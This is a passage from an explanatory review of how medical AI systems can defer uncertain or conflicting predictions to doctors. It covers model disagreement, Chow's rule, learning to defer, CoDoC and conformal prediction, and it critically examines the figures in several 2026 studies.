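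That figure is higher than either model's accuracy, but it leaves out the 64 studies on which they conflicted. Accuracy on agreed cases can be high simply because a system answers few cases. Two models that agreed on only the 20 easiest X-rays might be right on all 20 and leave the other 214 for a doctor.

Suppose a hospital would otherwise use Claude alone. Claude made 54 errors, and GPT-4 agreed with 38 of them. Deferring the 64 studies on which the models disagreed would catch the other 16 errors (30%), but 48 of the deferrals (75%) would be needless. Choosing 64 studies at random would catch about 15 errors, so disagreement with GPT-4 is almost worthless as a warning for this hospital.

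If the hospital would otherwise use GPT-4, the same 64 deferrals catch 49 of its 87 errors, and only 15 are needless. The two numbers therefore depend on which result the system would have propagated. When two models conflict on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the more accurate model is right in at least half of the conflicts. At least half of the deferrals are therefore needless compared with simply reporting the better model's answer. (The published counts are one case out, because Claude's 16 errors in these conflicts should match 16 correct answers from GPT-4.)

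When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can disagree and both be wrong. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), two models extracted facts from 400 pathology reports. They gave different wrong answers in 8.2% of cases and the same wrong answer in 14.0%. Comparing their answers would reveal just over a third of the cases in which both were wrong, and probably less, because the software that compared free-text answers tended to overstate differences.

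Siam and colleagues also tested 50 of the X-ray studies with written notes added, and report that the models were right on 91.3% of the cases where they agreed. This result is unreliable because the notes contained the answers. The dataset had no clinical notes, so the team generated them from its answer labels, with a phrase affirming each condition labelled present and a phrase denying each one labelled absent.

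The arithmetic is also wrong. The 91.3% is 42 correct answers out of the 46 cases on which the models agreed. An agreed answer is right only if both models are right, and Claude was right on only 38 of the 50 cases, so at most 38 agreed answers could be right. The other published figures fit 38 correct answers out of 46, or 82.6%, which is slightly below GPT-4's 84% on all 50 cases. The paper also labels 39 of the 50 cases as positive, but reports only 38 positives in the full set of 234 from which the 50 were drawn.

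### Conflict inside a kidney-tumour model

Liang, Bhattacharjee and Campbell (2026), in *Beyond Gate Weights*, looked for conflict within a single model. The model uses CT scans to distinguish clear cell kidney cancer, the most common type, from other types. One branch processes the image itself and another processes 73 measurements of the tumour's shape, brightness and texture, known as radiomics. The final score is a sum:

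score = image term + radiomics term + a constant

Liang and colleagues count a conflict when one term raises the score for clear cell cancer and the other lowers it.

| Patients | Conflicts | Errors with conflict | Errors without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test set (60) | 17 (28.3%) | 6 of 17 (35.3%) | 11 of 43 (25.6%) |
| External test set (41) | 14 (34.1%) | 4 of 14 (28.6%) | 7 of 27 (25.9%) |

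The error rate was higher when the models conflicted in both sets, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If one of the six errors among the conflicting cases in the internal set had been a correct answer, the error rate for those cases would have been 29.4% instead of 35.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the internal set runs from about 16 points lower with conflict to 36 points higher, so the data are compatible with disagreement being either useless or very useful as a signal of error. If the true difference is about 10 points, a study would need roughly 900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

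A larger study still wouldn't show whether conflict between complete models signals an error, because the branches aren't complete models. The sign of a branch's term shows which way it moves the score, not which diagnosis the branch would give alone. The branches also depend on each other, since the radiomics measurements control how much of each image feature enters the sum. The radiomics term alone had an AUROC of 0.519, where 0.5 is chance, so a contradiction from it gives little reason to doubt the result.

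The three studies can be compared by the share of cases deferred to a doctor and the share of errors caught. If the share of errors caught is no higher than the share of cases deferred, deferring cases when models disagree works no better than deferring the same number at random.

| Study and result that the system would otherwise report | Cases deferred | Errors caught | Needless deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
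| Fang and colleagues, commercial program | 45% | 77% | 65% |
| Siam and colleagues, Claude | 27% | 30% | 75% |
| Siam and colleagues, GPT-4 | 27% | 56% | 23% |
| Liang and colleagues, internal set | 28% | 35% | 65% |
| Liang and colleagues, external set | 34% | 36% | 71% |

Each row describes one rule for detecting conflict. A risk-coverage curve repeats the comparison at every possible threshold.

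### Agreement before and after discussion

When language models answer in rounds, how useful agreement is as a signal depends on when the system measures it. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a system that takes eight answers from one small language model. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

On three sets of medical exam questions, agreement in the first round separated right from wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. Agreement in the last round did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.51. The system stops as soon as all eight answers match, so nearly every question ends in full agreement. In later rounds, the system also prompts the model to move toward a more certain answer. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the final answer was wrong on 13.4% of questions where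 all eight answers matched in the first round and on 58.2% of those where they didn't match until the fourth. A deferral rule should therefore use the first-round answers, before discussion removes the disagreement.

The eight answers agreed from the start on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. To test them, the team retrieved documents with arguments against each answer and asked the model again. With neutral instructions, this overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. The test therefore makes wrong answers easier to find but misses most of them. Deferring the overturned answers would catch 12 of the 100 errors and needlessly defer about 23 correct answers.

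*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a much stronger signal, but its result doesn't show how many errors deferral would catch. In the study, 34 language models answered 169 radiology questions, and the share of models choosing the most popular answer had a correlation of 0.88 with the share that were right. These two shares are equal whenever the most popular answer is right, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed if the majority is usually right.

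Other researchers compare the reasons for answers as well as the answers. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that agreement between three lung cancer models' predictions was above 0.99, while the similarity between their explanations was below 0.26. The paper treats this as a reason for distrust. Different reasons can also make agreement more convincing, because models that rely on different parts of an image are less likely to make the same mistake. This does not apply when a model relies on something irrelevant, and some of the failures in this study involved attention to areas outside the lungs. Comparing reasons looks like a weak trigger for deferral so far. Among the unanimous MedQA answers, agreement between the model's reasons separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.587.

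A system can also measure disagreement on a continuous scale. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes running the first model's answer through a second model and calculating how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. The second model doesn't have to generate its own answer, but if both models share a misconception, both will assign the wrong answer a high probability.

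### Predicting disagreement from the image

Developers can train one model to predict from an image how much radiologists will disagree about it, instead of comparing several models' outputs. Such a model could flag an image on which all the compared models agree but radiologists would not. According to Kang and Mussmann's summary in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), Raghu and colleagues (2019) found that training a model to predict disagreement between medical experts worked better than inferring it from a classifier's confidence.

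Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, had the data to try this on a large scale. They collected 103,592 interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, with up to 36 readers for one image. They then trained a model to predict two rates for each image: how often radiologists disagree with one another, and how often AI models disagree with radiologists. The table gives the average for all findings and for three individual ones. (Atelectasis is a partly collapsed lung, and pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.)

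| Finding | Between radiologists: observed (predicted) | AI and radiologists: observed (predicted) | Between AI models: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% (36.0%) | 32.3% (35.1%) | 33.8% |
| Normal X-ray | 26.4% (39.2%) | 44.1% (50.4%) | 24.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.6% (35.2%) | 34.0% (36.4%) | 20.9% |
| Atelectasis | 30.8% (38.2%) | 38.4% (45.3%) | 52.9% |

The predicted averages are close to the observed ones, but a model that returned 36% for every image would match them just as well. Deferral requires a model that can identify the individual images on which readers will disagree, and the published results don't test that. The rates for individual findings are a little more informative. Predictions of disagreement between radiologists were poor. For example, a normal X-ray had the lowest observed rate of the nine categories but the highest predicted one. Predictions of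 disagreement between AI and radiologists were much better, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the predicted and observed rates.

The last column shows a risk in comparing models only with each other. When judging whether an X-ray was normal, the AI models disagreed with one another on 24.4% of readings but with radiologists on 44.1%. For atelectasis, they disagreed with one another more often than with radiologists. A fusion model that deferred to a doctor when models conflicted would return many atelectasis cases and relatively few disputes about whether an X-ray is normal, even though the AI models differed from radiologists more often about normal X-rays than about atelectasis.

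*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier proposal for what a hospital might do with such predictions. The study covers 9,775 patients whose chest X-rays a Vietnamese hospital had read with an AI program between 2019 and 2022. The paper reports that the radiologist and the program disagreed on 6.5% of results on average, but the disagreement rates in its table average 5.3%, and 6.5% is the table's average prevalence. One radiologist wrote more than 99% of the reports after seeing the program's output, which probably reduced disagreement.

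A low disagreement rate can also hide a complete failure to detect a disease. The radiologist and the program disagreed about pneumonia in only 0.1% of patients, but just 0.1% had pneumonia in their reports, and the program missed every case.

The proposed system would require the radiologist to answer yes or no for each serious finding on which it predicted disagreement. Where it predicted agreement, it would add the program's positive findings to the report automatically, and the radiologist would remove any that were wrong. The team estimated that this would reduce radiologists' workload by 4.8%, but they never trained a model to predict disagreement. They simulated one by randomly flagging 80% of real disagreements and 3% of agreements.

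The estimate depends heavily on how often the simulated model wrongly flags agreements. If 5.3% of results involve a disagreement, then among 1,000 results the model would correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag 28. If it wrongly flagged 10% of agreements instead of 3%, there would be 95 false flags, and the workload would rise by 12%. Because disagreement is so rare in this setting, even a fairly accurate predictor can produce mostly needless reviews.

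Predicted disagreement also differs from predicted error because it tends to identify ambiguous images, and the doctor who receives one may be no more certain than the models. Kang and Mussmann argue that errors on ambiguous cases should count for less. When they predicted high blood pressure from survey data, weighting each error by how far the patient's reading was from the diagnostic threshold lowered the error rate from 21.7% to 14.8%. If conflict mostly picks out borderline cases, the share of errors caught will overstate the benefit of deferral. But cases that are hard to read can be serious. Many of the bleeds that the commercial program missed were faint, and a patient with a faint bleed may still need urgent treatment.

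## Rules for returning a case to a doctor

A hospital can't defer every case on which its predictors disagree, and some cases without a conflict need a doctor too. A deferral rule therefore has to compare the expected harm of a wrong result with the burden of asking a doctor.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on automatic character recognition. Chow's rule is to defer when deferral has a lower expected loss than every other available action.

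Suppose a missed disease costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a deferral costs 0.5. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. If the probability of disease is p, the expected costs are:

- report "no disease": 20p
- report "disease": 1 − p
- defer: 0.5

The system reports "no disease" when p is below 2.5% and "disease" when p is above 50%, because those reports have the lowest expected loss in those ranges, and it defers in between. The deferral range is asymmetric because a miss carries a much larger loss than a false alarm. If the two losses were equal, the range would be symmetric around 50%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the loss from deferring is a fifth of the loss from an error, which puts the thresholds at 20% and 80%.

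For the woman with sudden breathlessness, the average of the three models' outputs was 0.46, so the system would defer. But the product rule, at a prevalence of 10%, combined the same outputs into 0.98, so the system would report an embolism. Chow's rule takes the combined probability as given, so it cannot correct it.

The two reports have the same expected loss, 0.95, when p = 1/21 (4.8%). Deferral is therefore never worthwhile if its expected loss is more than 0.95.

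*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. The 2020 paper weakens this objection by pointing out that the system only needs to place each patient on the correct side of each threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same decision. The lower threshold is harder to satisfy. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of a group of patients have the disease, a developer needs at least 119 patients from that group, all of them healthy.

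### When the doctor can be wrong

A doctor's errors matter more when disease is likely, because there is more disease to miss. A fixed deferral penalty of 0.5 ignores this. Suppose a reading carries a penalty of 0.3, a missed case carries a penalty of 20, and the doctor misses 10% of disease. If p is the probability of disease, the expected penalty for deferral is 0.3 + 0.1 × 20 × p, or 0.3 + 2p. At a probability of 30%, that is 0.9, so flagging the patient as diseased is better, with an expected penalty of 0.7, even though disease is far from certain.

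The deferral zone shrinks quickly as the doctor's miss rate rises:

| Share of disease the doctor misses | Report "no disease" below | Report "disease" above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 23% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 12% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 6.4% |

These figures ignore the doctor's false alarms, which would shrink the zone a little more.

The miss rate in this calculation has to be the doctor's rate on deferred cases, which may be much higher than on ordinary ones. Deferral itself may change that rate. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

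### Learning to defer

Instead of setting the doctor's error rate by hand, developers can estimate it from data. This is the idea behind learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018. The system has two parts, a classifier that gives a diagnosis and a rejector that decides whether to use it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the best possible rejector for the case where all errors cost the same:

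defer if P(doctor is right | x) ≥ the highest probability of any diagnosis, given x

Suppose the classifier gives its leading diagnosis a 70% chance. The system defers to a doctor if doctors are right on 80% of similar patients, and reports the classifier's answer if they are right on only 60%. A doctor who is less accurate than the classifier overall can still be the better choice for some patients, perhaps because the doctor can see something that isn't in the classifier's data.

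In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a way to train both parts together so that, with enough data, the system learns this rule. They treat "defer" as an extra answer alongside the diagnoses. Training rewards the system for choosing the correct diagnosis and, on cases the doctor got right, for choosing "defer" as well. After training, the system defers whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every diagnosis. The training data must therefore include a doctor's answer for each case as well as the true diagnosis.

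Doctors' performance also changes over a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule fitted to average performance would send too many cases to a tired doctor and too few to a fresh one. The system Mou and colleagues built uses the doctor's recent record of right and wrong answers to help decide whether to defer. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, including chest X-rays, but the tests used simulated doctors. In a clinic, the system would get feedback on the doctor's answers only for cases it had deferred, and perhaps weeks later.

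### CoDoC

Many hospitals buy AI models that they are not allowed to retrain, so they cannot train a classifier and rejector together. CoDoC, a system that Google and DeepMind researchers published in 2023, works with such models and does not use the patient's image. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that, for each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease.

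CoDoC calculates whether the clinician or the AI model does better at each possible score. When the score is below the AI model's threshold, the model's answer is "no disease", so deferring to the clinician helps if the clinician would detect a disease and hurts if the clinician would raise a false alarm. Above the threshold, deferring helps if the clinician would correctly clear the patient and hurts if the clinician would miss a disease. The advantage function is the difference between help and harm at each score, weighted by how much the developer values sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC defers wherever this function is positive, which is usually in a middle range of scores.

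When few cases are positive, many different ranges fit the past data equally well. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, an earlier version of the 2023 paper, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) therefore smooth the distributions of scores before calculating the advantage. They fitted the rule for UK breast screening on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 had cancer.

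They then tested CoDoC on 25,856 other women, of whom 414 had cancer. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. At one setting, using CoDoC and deferring some cases to this procedure gave a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for the procedure alone, and a slightly higher sensitivity. It also required 1.4 fewer readings per woman. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although these two specificities imply a reduction of about a fifth.

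At another setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0% while specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues call the lower specificity "non-inferior" because they allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. Per 10,000 women, this setting detects about 5 more cancers and raises 98 more false alarms, or 18 false alarms for each extra cancer. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the change is barely worthwhile before counting the readings it saves.

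For tuberculosis, the team tried CoDoC with five commercial chest X-ray programs. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. The team showed that no deferral rule based on the program's score could have significantly improved results for the other two. A system can't use a program's score to decide when to ask a doctor if the program's errors occur at the same scores as its correct answers, or at scores where doctors do no better.

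All of these results come from past cases, so no doctor in the study knew that a system had deferred a case. CoDoC also assumes that the doctor's performance at a given score stays the same. Later work, such as that of Mou and colleagues, has begun to drop this assumption.

### A separate gate for conflict

A rule based only on the combined probability can't distinguish models that disagree from models that are both uncertain, because outputs of 0.92 and 0.08 for a clot have the same average as two outputs of 0.5. When the models disagree, one of them is probably using faulty information, such as an old blood sample, and the doctor can look for it. When both are uncertain, there may be no error to find, and the patient needs a new test.

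A threshold on the average probability can also fail to return a case to a doctor when the models conflict. With the values used above, the system reports "disease" at any probability over 50%, so it does so when two models return 0.97 and 0.06, which average 0.515. It reports "no disease" below 2.5%. If nine of ten models return 0.001 and the tenth returns 0.20, the average is 0.021, so the system reports "no disease" despite the tenth model's estimate of a one-in-five chance.

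A conflict gate prevents this by measuring disagreement before the outputs are averaged. The system propagates a result only if it passes both the probability threshold and the gate. The simplest measure is the difference between the highest and lowest outputs, which is 0.84 for the first pair of models and 0 for the second. Another uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the averaged output is 1 bit for both pairs. The average of the two models' own entropies is 0.40 bits for the confident pair and 1 bit for the ignorant pair. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives 0.60 bits of disagreement for the confident pair and none for the other. (κ is no substitute, because it can be high even when models agree.)

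Disagreement is easy to measure incorrectly. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a group of image models has made a mistake. The network receives the group's confidence and a second signal that the paper calls internal disagreement, calculated as the entropy of the averaged output. When there are only two possible answers, that entropy follows directly from the averaged confidence, so the second signal adds no information. The two pairs of models above would give the network identical inputs. The method reduced a summary measure of error over all deferral rates by 68.2% on average across twelve sets of medical images, but on the tasks with two answers the gain can't have come from detecting disagreement.

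A conflict gate isn't always worth its extra deferrals. If the combined probability is as accurate for patients with conflicting predictors as for everyone else, Chow's rule already accounts for the risk. In the intensive care study by Bakumenko and colleagues, the average combined risk for patients with a conflict was close to their actual death rate. The case for a gate then depends on whether doctors can resolve conflicts more easily than other uncertain cases, for example by finding a mislabelled sample.

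### An ensemble that can answer "indeterminate"

Harib, Fouad and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Dirichlet Distribution-Based Trust-Adaptive Ensemble Approach for Pneumonia Classification*, built a system with two such gates for children's chest X-rays. It works as follows:

1. Eight pre-trained models each give a yes-or-no answer about pneumonia.
2. The system converts each answer into amounts of support for three outcomes, so that "indeterminate" is a possible result in its own right.
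3. It multiplies each model's support by a trust score, which it keeps updating.
4. It pools the support as evidence in a Dirichlet distribution.
5. It gives a diagnosis only if the leading outcome is far enough ahead and the total evidence is large enough. Otherwise it defers and records why.

A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and its parameters work like counts. In the usual form, every outcome starts with a count of 1 and evidence adds to it. If the two outcomes are pneumonia and no pneumonia, eight units of evidence for each give counts of 9 and 9, and so a probability of 50%. With no evidence, the counts are 1 and 1, which also gives 50%. The totals, 18 and 2, distinguish the two situations. Strong evidence on both sides fails the check on how far ahead the leading outcome is, and missing evidence fails the check on the total.

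On 200 test images, a simple majority vote was right 94.5% of the time. When Harib and colleagues made two of the models give the opposite of their real answers, the vote's accuracy dropped to 83.0%. In both tests, their system deferred 1% to 2% of the images and made no errors on the rest.

Most of this improvement came from weighting and pooling the answers differently, not from deferral. The majority vote was wrong on 11 images in the first test and 34 in the second, while the new system deferred at most four in each. It must therefore have correctly diagnosed at least 7 of the 11 and at least 30 of the 34. An inverted model is easier to detect than a good model that is wrong about one patient, because it is wrong about almost every patient and its trust score soon falls. The new system made no errors, but with fewer than 200 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about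 1.5%.

### From a probability to a prediction set

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, and someone has to choose thresholds for the gates. Conformal prediction instead derives a threshold from the model's past errors. It outputs a prediction set, a list of the diagnoses that remain possible at a stated confidence level. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary model returns B with a probability of 75%. A conformal predictor might return B and D at 95% confidence, and the doctor can then order tests to distinguish those two.

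The method needs calibration data, which are cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use to train the model. For each case, the developers calculate a score that is high when the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. A common choice is 1 minus that probability.

Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and the target is 90% confidence. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. A new patient's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff. This assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new patient is drawn from the same population as the calibration patients, in no special order. The 90% chance holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists.

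If the cutoff is 0.70, the prediction set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. A patient with a 0.92 probability of embolism gets a set containing only "embolism". The woman's combined probability of 0.46 gives a set containing both "embolism" and "no embolism", because neither can be excluded at that confidence level. A set with both answers doesn't settle the diagnosis, so it is a natural reason to return the case to a doctor. A lower cutoff can also produce an empty set. At 0.40, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.60, and the woman's two answers have only 0.46 and 0.54.

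But when applied to the combined output, this is still a probability threshold, so it can't distinguish confident disagreement between two models from ignorance in both. Building a separate set for each model would help. If the same cutoff of 0.70 applied to all three models in the woman's case, the scan model's set would contain only "embolism", the laboratory model's set would contain only "no embolism", and the record model's set would contain both. The first two sets don't overlap, which indicates a conflict, while the third indicates ignorance.

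### Prediction sets in a lung cancer study

Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, tried to predict whether advanced lung cancer would respond to chemotherapy and immunotherapy. Separate models used PET scans, the variety of the patient's T-cells (a kind of immune cell), and signalling proteins in the blood. The fusion model averaged the probabilities from two of these models, and conformal prediction turned the average into a set of possible answers at 80% confidence. They treated a set containing both "response" and "no response" as a warning. The study had 27 patients with a known outcome, of whom 18 responded.

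For one patient who later responded, the PET model alone wrongly predicted no response. Adding the T-cell model produced a set containing both "response" and "no response", so the system flagged the case instead of reporting the wrong prediction. For another responder, the PET model alone returned both answers, and adding the T-cell model left only the wrong one. Yaseen and colleagues chose these patients as illustrations.

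The published rates show how deferral performed overall:

| Time of prediction | Patients deferred | Errors caught | Needless deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 3 of 27 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Three weeks into treatment | 4 of 27 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

Before treatment, the system deferred three patients and would have been right about all of them. Three weeks into treatment, it deferred four and would have been wrong about three. With so few patients, both results could easily be due to chance.

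The prediction sets still worked as designed. Their capture rate, the share of sets that contain the true answer, was 78% and 81% against a target of 80%. (Papers on conformal prediction call this coverage, but papers on deferral use coverage to mean the share of cases on which a system gives a result.) A set with both answers always contains the true one, so deferred patients raise the capture rate and all the errors occur among the other patients. If a system with a 95% capture rate defers half its patients, 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it defers 80%, 25% of its answers are wrong.

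### Separate guarantees for acting and deferring

*Act or Defer* (Zitnik Lab, 2026) describes StratCP, a method that gives one guarantee for patients on whom the system acts and another for those it defers.

StratCP decides which patients to act on by comparing each patient's score with the scores of calibration patients for whom the same diagnosis would have been wrong. It then selects as many patients as it can while keeping the expected share of wrong diagnoses among them (the false discovery rate) at or below a preset value, such as 5%.

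StratCP defers everyone else with a prediction set. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cutoff from the full calibration data would produce sets that miss the true diagnosis too often. StratCP therefore applies its selection rule to the calibration patients as well, keeps only those it would have deferred, and calculates the cutoff from them. The sets then capture the true diagnosis at the promised rate among deferred patients. An optional step groups diagnoses that call for similar treatment, to give the doctor a more useful list.

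In a test with 39 eye conditions and a 5% error limit, StratCP acted on an average of 119.2 patients and got 4.8% of their diagnoses wrong. Ordinary conformal prediction acted on 97.5 and got 4.0% wrong. But in a test for a genetic mutation in brain tumours, ordinary conformal prediction exceeded the limit, with 9.6% of its positive results wrong, compared with 4.6% for StratCP.

A false discovery rate counts every wrong diagnosis equally. Under the penalties used for Chow's rule, a 5% error rate among reports of "no disease" gives an average penalty of 1 per patient, twice the penalty for deferring them. StratCP can select patients separately for each diagnosis, so a developer can set a stricter error limit for reports of "no disease" than for reports of disease.

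### Limiting the most harmful errors

A high capture rate doesn't protect patients with a rare, serious disease. If 20 of 1,000 skin patients have melanoma, a system can leave melanoma out of all 20 sets and still have a capture rate of 98%. Even a set that includes melanoma doesn't help if the system then books a routine follow-up. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore limit the rate of severe action errors:

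share of patients with a severe disease who receive a harmful action ≤ δ

Clinicians decide in advance which diseases are severe and which actions are harmful for them, and they score how bad each combination of disease and action is. For melanoma, routine follow-up scores 10, a dermatology referral 4, a biopsy 1 and the urgent specialist pathway 0. The system considers every possible prediction set for a patient and finds the action that goes with each. It then chooses between the sets using those scores, the probability that the set is right, and a penalty if the action would be harmful in severe disease. The penalty grows with the patient's probability of having a severe disease.

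This method reduced severe action errors from 4.68% to 0.54% on chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and other lung conditions. The average modelled penalty rose from 0.391 to 1.181 because more patients without a severe disease received cautious treatment. Always taking the safest action would have given a penalty of 2.935. The result depends on the penalties chosen, and the error rate was 3.05% when Li and Yu halved those for harmful actions.

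The system then checks on separate data whether the evidence supports the claimed limit. The word "refuse" in the paper's title refers to these claims, not to patients. For one melanoma patient, the system refused to claim that its error rate for melanoma was below 1%, because it had too few cases to support that. It still returned melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) as possible diagnoses and chose the urgent pathway.

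Certifying a low error rate takes many cases. The system made no errors on 42 patients with squamous cell carcinoma, but Li and Yu could not certify an error rate below 5%. Their upper limit on the error rate was 21.6% because they tested many versions of the system at once. Testing only one version would have lowered it to about 7%, which is still too high. To certify a 1% limit on the chest X-rays, they would have needed at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, and they had 366.

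Li and Yu also added referral to a doctor as an action. On the chest X-rays, the modelled loss fell from 1.080 to between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the penalty for a referral. At the lowest penalty, the system referred every patient. Their model treats referral as harmless, so their method is Chow's rule with a doctor assumed to be perfect and a very small penalty for referral.

### What the guarantees leave open

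Conformal guarantees are averages over both patients and the calibration samples a hospital might have collected. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object to relying on the second average. The usual theorem describes the average result of recalibrating again and again with fresh data, but a hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same cutoff for thousands of patients. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ten calibration patients are enough, even though it holds for samples of any size.

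They tested this on images of colon tissue with a target capture rate of 90%. With ten calibration images, 19% of calibration samples gave a capture rate below 85%, close to the calculated chance of about 20%. The cutoff in this case is the highest of the ten scores, so the capture rate falls below 85% if all ten come from the lowest 85% of scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰. With 200 images, the problem had almost disappeared.

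A guarantee that holds on average over all patients can hide a low capture rate among those whose predictors conflict. Suppose one patient in six has conflicting predictors, and the capture rate is 97% for everyone else. If the overall rate is 90%, the guarantee holds even though the rate is only 55% for patients with a conflict, the group for whom the hospital wanted the guarantee.

Defenders of conformal methods have answers to both points. Under a stricter guarantee, a single calibration will be good enough with high probability. Kladny and colleagues accept that this addresses their objection, but find it informative only with very large samples. Li and Yu's certificates are of this kind, and the number of cases they need supports that finding. Developers can also calibrate separately for a group of patients, as StratCP does for those it defers. The same approach would work for patients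 whose predictors conflict, but if one patient in six has a conflict, collecting 200 of them requires about 1,200 patients with known diagnoses.

None of these answers helps if the patients or equipment change after calibration. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, for example, the capture rate fell from 90% to 84% on images from other devices.

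### Urgent cases

Waiting for a doctor harms some patients more than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty for deferring that varies from case to case, so a system can account for urgency.

In the earlier example, the doctor's reading carries a loss of 0.3 and the doctor misses 10% of disease. If the delay does a quarter as much harm as a miss to a patient who has the disease, the expected loss from deferral is 0.3 + 7p, where p is the probability of disease. The system should then defer only when p is between 2.3% and 8.8%, and raise the alarm at once when p is higher. This is reasonable if the alarm moves a scan to the front of the queue. If the alarm starts treatment with a risky drug, and a false alarm carries a loss of 10 instead of 1, the upper limit rises to 57% and most uncertain patients should wait for the doctor despite the delay.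 The same hospital may therefore need different deferral rules for different actions on the same result.

### When doctors are scarce

A hospital may have too few doctors to read every case its deferral rule sends them. It can limit the share of cases the system defers and choose the thresholds that give the lowest expected loss within that limit. The system should then defer the cases where deferral reduces expected loss the most, which are not necessarily those with a probability of disease nearest 50%. With the same doctor and no delay, deferring a patient with a 5% probability reduces expected loss by 0.55 compared with the best automatic report. Deferring a patient with a 20% probability reduces it by only 0.10, even though 20% is closer to 50%, because flagging that patient is already a fairly good option.

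In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) let the threshold depend on how many cases are already waiting. Each new deferral makes later patients wait longer, so its penalty M grows with the queue. If the penalty for a wrong answer is c, the system defers when its chance of being right is below 1 − M/c. With c = 20, that threshold is 95% when M is 1 and drops to 80% when a long queue raises M to 4. When reviewers couldn't keep up in tests on medical exam questions, this approach did much better than one that ignored the queue.

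Saketos and colleagues' system has to learn how reliable its answers are, but it gets feedback only on the cases it defers to experts. If it overestimates the reliability of some type of answer, it stops deferring those cases and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. They therefore make it assume the lowest plausible accuracy until it has enough reviews. Their analysis assumes that the experts are always right and that all wrong answers are equally harmful, so the system would need changes before a hospital could use it.

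Under a queue-dependent rule, two identical patients can also be treated differently. The system may defer one to a doctor on a quiet morning and give the other an automatic result on a busy night. When the queue is full, the system in this model cannot defer, so it gives its own answer however uncertain that answer is.

### When no doctor is available

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a study of drug choice where specialists are few, warns that its confidence scores are not yet a usable deferral rule, because a clinic would have to set the threshold in advance, keep checking it, and arrange for someone to review the deferred cases. If nobody reviews those cases, the patients are left without a result.

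Withholding a result is safe only if ordinary care continues without it. A worklist program may treat a missing number as zero and put the scan at the back of the queue, which has the same effect as reporting "no disease". A deferred case therefore needs its own status that other programs can recognise, and a time limit that triggers a fallback.

The right action then depends on the harm each option could do, which the system can compare without deciding which predictor is right. The models' outputs for the woman range from 0.06 to 0.92, so the expected harm could be as high as 18.4 for reporting "no embolism" but at most 0.94 for raising an alarm. The safe default is therefore to move her scan to the front of the queue, which all three models' outputs already supported.

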